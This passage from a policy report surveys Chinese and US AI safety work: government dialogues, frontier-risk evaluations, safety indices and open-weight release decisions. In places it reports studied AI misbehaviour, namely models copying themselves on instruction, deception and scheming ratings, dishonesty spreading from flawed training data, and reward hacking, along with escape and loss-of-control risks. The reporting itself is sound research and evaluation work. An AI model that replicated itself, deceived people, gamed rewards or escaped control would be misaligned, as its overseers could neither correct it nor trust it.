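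The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, reads the official statements more hopefully. It presents Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, consistent with years of Chinese willingness to cooperate. Its best supporting example is from 2023, when Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted systems evaluated throughout their life cycle so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to the research problem of reliable shutdown. Most of the other official quotations in the collection are about diplomacy, often through the United Nations, and MIRI chose them because they were promising. The collection shows that Chinese officials can raise such concerns in public,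 but not how often those concerns decide policy.

Even so, the scientists' own meaning is clear. The Singapore texts define loss of control and list ways to measure it. Yao, whom MIRI also quotes, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Officials may be coming to share these concerns. In a September 2026 headline in its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. The ambiguity mainly affects how much state support the scientists can expect for addressing the problems they have named.

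### Washington's empty seat

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, the other country whose participation matters most. The overall loss of government support was probably small. Song and colleagues described the first edition as "backed by 33 governments", and the contributor pages that the UK government published in February 2026 name 29 countries. But the earlier figure probably included the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, which also have nominees on the 2026 panel. If so, the comparable total for 2026 is 32, a net loss of one.

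The contributor pages do not explain the American absence, and no official reason has emerged. US policy makes a deliberate withdrawal plausible. President Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the following month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on the issue under President Joe Biden recalls that the new team's approach was to dismiss AI safety entirely. But the United States still had a nominee in July 2025, so hostility at the start of the year cannot by itself explain the timing.

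Leading American developers reviewed the Report's draft, as did two South Korean firms and one from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company did. The list of reviewers does not show whether the writers invited any Chinese firm. The US government, unlike China's, did not take part.

### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the United States and China began badly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped.

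Talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments resumed in 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two governments agreed to set up an official AI dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

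CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But in the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses the new term while China's State Council keeps the old one. The difference matters to researchers because the first Singapore edition reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general.

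*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its article is weak evidence for such an important agreement. The article also reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

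Some American specialists expect little from such talks. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". McGuire would keep the dialogue narrow and use export controls to force a change. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, is more open to talks in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but recalls earlier rounds that turned into exchanges of grievances. Kimmel also cites a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

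The rivalry also makes joint work harder for the scientists themselves, even when they agree on what to study. The US government has put BAAI, whose researchers signed the first three IDAIS statements, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, and members of Congress have proposed restricting AI research with China. Third countries have more freedom to collaborate. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave.

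Still, the governments have taken up two things the scientists asked for. The Venice signatories wanted incidents reported through an international body, and independent testing before release has been a theme of IDAIS since 2023. There is no proof that the dialogues put these items on the official agenda, and exchanging testing practices would be a modest start. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Caixin's caption still described the next round of talks as scheduled for that month.

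## Whether Chinese laboratories work on the agreed priorities

In Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS signatories asked researchers to turn red lines into tests. The closest Chinese response came in July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Its red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings like the thresholds proposed in Venice. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release.

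### Tests for the red lines

Shanghai AI Lab applied the scheme at once. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, eight from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line. The table lists the results alongside the relevant Beijing red lines.

| Risk area | Result, July 2025 | Beijing red line |
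|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical | Evaluators could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | Weapons |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Deception |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Self-improvement |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Replication |
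| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | None |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | None directly |

The evaluation closely follows the Beijing list, except that it has no separate test for power seeking. The collusion test comes closest, since it looks at groups of agents that use fraud to obtain money or information. The evaluation also addresses the Singapore priority of assessing loss-of-control risk. Its methods overlap with Western ones, since the laboratory did part of the work with Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

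The absence of red results depends on where the evaluators drew the lines, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In experiments on self-replication, for example, a Fudan University team led by Pan Xudong, an IDAIS signatory and a contributor to the 2026 Singapore edition, gave open-weight models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. In the first experiments, reported in December 2024, two models produced a separate running copy in half or more of the trials. The team concluded that AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication. Seven months later, the Shanghai evaluators put most models in the green zone for the same risk.

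The two results are compatible. The Fudan team tested whether a model could copy itself when asked, with its parameters already accessible. That covers only one of the steps listed in the International AI Safety Report, and an escaping model would have to attempt all of them without being instructed to. The difference also shows that two Chinese groups working on the same agreed red line had no common definition of crossing it.

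The Shanghai laboratory has continued the evaluation. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models in five of the areas. Eight were Chinese, including models from ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, none of which had been in the first round. DeepSeek was not included this time. On deception, they found that when as little as 1 to 5% of the training examples in an experiment were flawed, models became dishonest in unrelated areas as well. The group also tested a training method that made models up to 62% less susceptible to manipulation. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents picking up unsafe habits as they build up their own memory and tools.

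In testing that ended in January 2026, the group found that models solved easy and moderately hard hacking exercises but failed those that needed long planning. By August, a Chinese developer was holding back a model because it was so good at finding security flaws. At this pace, evaluations done once or twice a year can quickly become outdated, which is one argument for continuous monitoring.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores models on cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control, and tracks the scores over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers results from the platform's earlier version, reports that the highest score on record rose over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed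 low and stable throughout. Cyber risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later fell.

Version 2.0 followed on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that risk scores had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version can change both the scoring scale and the models tested, so this rise may not be comparable with the earlier percentages. In May the newsletter had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The platform, a Chinese project that publishes unflattering comparisons of Chinese models, serves two Singapore priorities, evaluation and the monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem.

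State-linked testers have moved in the same direction, but more slowly. CAICT added "frontier safety" to its benchmark in February 2026, covering deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. It also publishes results without naming the models, so outsiders cannot use them to check a particular developer.

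### How much research, and how much of it joint

These projects come from a handful of institutions, so they do not show how much of China's AI research goes to the agreed priorities. Counting papers would show this only if safety were defined narrowly. Until 2026, for example, the categories in CAICT's own benchmark were content safety, resistance to adversarial inputs, and the safety of applications. A count of all such work measures something different from a count of papers on deception or replication, and China's share could be much larger in one count than in the other. A fair comparison with the West would have to apply the narrower definition to both Chinese and Western papers, topic by topic.

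Most of the leading visible projects are evaluations. In February 2026, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing added another to those described above. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Chinese laboratories also work on building safer systems. The Shanghai laboratory's safety programme includes a project to prove mathematically that code written by AI agents is correct, and a model trained to reason about safety. Concordia AI reported in October that DeepSeek was working on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task.

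The Ditchley Park signatories asked for work on reliable shutdown, and the Venice signatories asked for ways to check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets. There is much less sign of Chinese laboratories working on either. Both problems are difficult, and verification also needs a foreign partner.

Some influential Chinese bodies also rank loss of control lower than the scientists do. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but rated the risk a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These priorities are reasonable for an institution concerned with present harms, but they differ from those of the 2026 Singapore edition, which lists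 systems that resist oversight among its three critical priorities.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a joint text from November 2026, ranks risks in a similar order. It names misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says that catastrophic risks, including loss of control, call for "forward-looking assessment". It also proposes coordinated model evaluations, ways to verify safety commitments, and shared incident reports, all of which IDAIS signatories had wanted. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the text. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as Europeans from Cambridge, Southampton and the non-profit SaferAI, but every member of the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or for the conference.

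Closer collaboration tends to involve Concordia AI. Its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere. Duan Yawen, who also works there, co-wrote the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents the safety features of agents already on the market. These joint papers map problems and practices, while the technical evaluations are mostly domestic. The Shanghai laboratory's version 1.5 has 21 authors, all from the laboratory, and all the institutions behind ForesightSafety Bench are Chinese. Four of the 21 also took part in the 2026 Singapore process, so some of the people who helped to agree the priorities are working on them, usually without foreign co-authors. The Chinese teams test American models, use foreign tools and publish in English, which lets Western researchers examine work they had no part in.

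### Company pledges and national guidance

Research institutes can test models, but developers decide whether to release them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments promoted by CAICT and an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, secure their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and advance frontier safety research. By July 2025 there were 22 signatories. Concordia AI lists the five new ones as Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. These five make phones, security products and network equipment, so the increase did little to add developers of leading models.

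The July text added a promise to take part in international dialogues and exchange good practice, which fits the purpose of IDAIS and the Singapore conferences. Signatories also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the text did not specify which risks and dropped an earlier reference to agents and robots. CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies carried out the commitments. Concordia AI found these "relatively generic", with little detail about any single company. The examples do not show whether a developer tested a model for replication or deception, or what it would do if the model failed. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026.

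National guidance has become more detailed over the same period. TC260, the committee that drafts China's main standards on AI safety, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw the committee's 2025 work as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 3.0 of the framework appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The new version keeps the structure of the earlier ones, which match risk categories with technical measures and governance rules, and updates all three.

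The framework matters mainly because standards may follow it. In March 2026 TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen. This gives Zhou, who took part in the Singapore process, a formal role in writing Chinese standards. At the group's first meeting he called for early work on frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. TC260's own priorities for the year were more immediate. They included agent safety, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people, but not loss of control.

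The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies in China and the West by the same standard. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table lists Zhipu AI under its international name, Z.ai.

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
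|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese developers score much better on current harms than on assessing dangerous capabilities, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud outscore Meta on current harms. None of the three had published a full safety framework. Disclosure raises a company's grade, so one that tests in private scores badly, though outsiders can do little to check such tests. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to answer the institute's survey.

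The leading Western companies are ahead on this measure but have also retreated from what the scientists asked for. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Nationality is also a poor predictor of which companies rank lowest, since one American, one Chinese and one French company failed.

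### Open weights as the hard case

The London signatories wanted developers to test open-weight models against agreed thresholds and delay releasing any that crossed them. This would be harder for Chinese developers than for most American ones, since publishing weights is central to how the Chinese companies compete. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the full weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not regard the open release of K3, DeepSeek V4 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk.

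Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on a second test, which required working attacks on real flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled settings while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, then released the weights on 28 August. It did not delay the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the company published them when it confirmed the model's identity.

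Z.ai's handling of this release is the best evidence that a Chinese developer has acted on the kind of measure agreed in London. Z.ai looked for a dangerous capability, said publicly that it had found one, and changed the release because of it. The two-week delay also gave defenders some time to find and repair flaws with the model's help. But no published threshold triggered the delay, and Z.ai set the release date when it announced the tests. It is therefore unclear what result, if any, would have stopped Z.ai from releasing the weights.

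The licence adds little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu open-sources GLM-5.3 weights, focusing on agentic coding and cyber defence"), anyone may run, modify and sell products built on the model. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review, and only if they want to offer the model as a service to others, so the requirement would not affect a criminal group. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

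In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai turned this experience into general advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, published in July 2026, to models that developers cannot withdraw after release. Many of the original safeguards assume that the developer still runs the model and can check users, filter answers or withdraw it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that without those controls, a lower level of capability should count as dangerous. They also say that developers should test the most harmful version that a skilled, well-funded group could make by retraining the model, rather than rely on how the released version behaves.

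The advice depends on which of the three zones a model falls in. A developer may publish the weights of a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or only to vetted users, and should suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They also warn that a series of releases can together increase risk a lot, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

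Much of this matches the Singapore priority on open-weight models, including the filtering of dangerous material from training data. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore edition, commented on the draft. The framework falls short of London in one important respect, because it recommends an overall judgement of a model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences rather than thresholds agreed beforehand. It does not commit Z.ai to following it. It also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though it keeps the Shanghai framework's red lines on loss of control.

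The same test applies to Western developers that publish weights, and their record is mixed. Tse and colleagues cite August 2025 research in which OpenAI deliberately retrained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the worst case, a step their framework recommends. Mistral, which also publishes weights, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, so they can still add safeguards or withdraw access after release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but with GLM-5.3 that lag was very short for cyber capabilities.

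Closed models can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.
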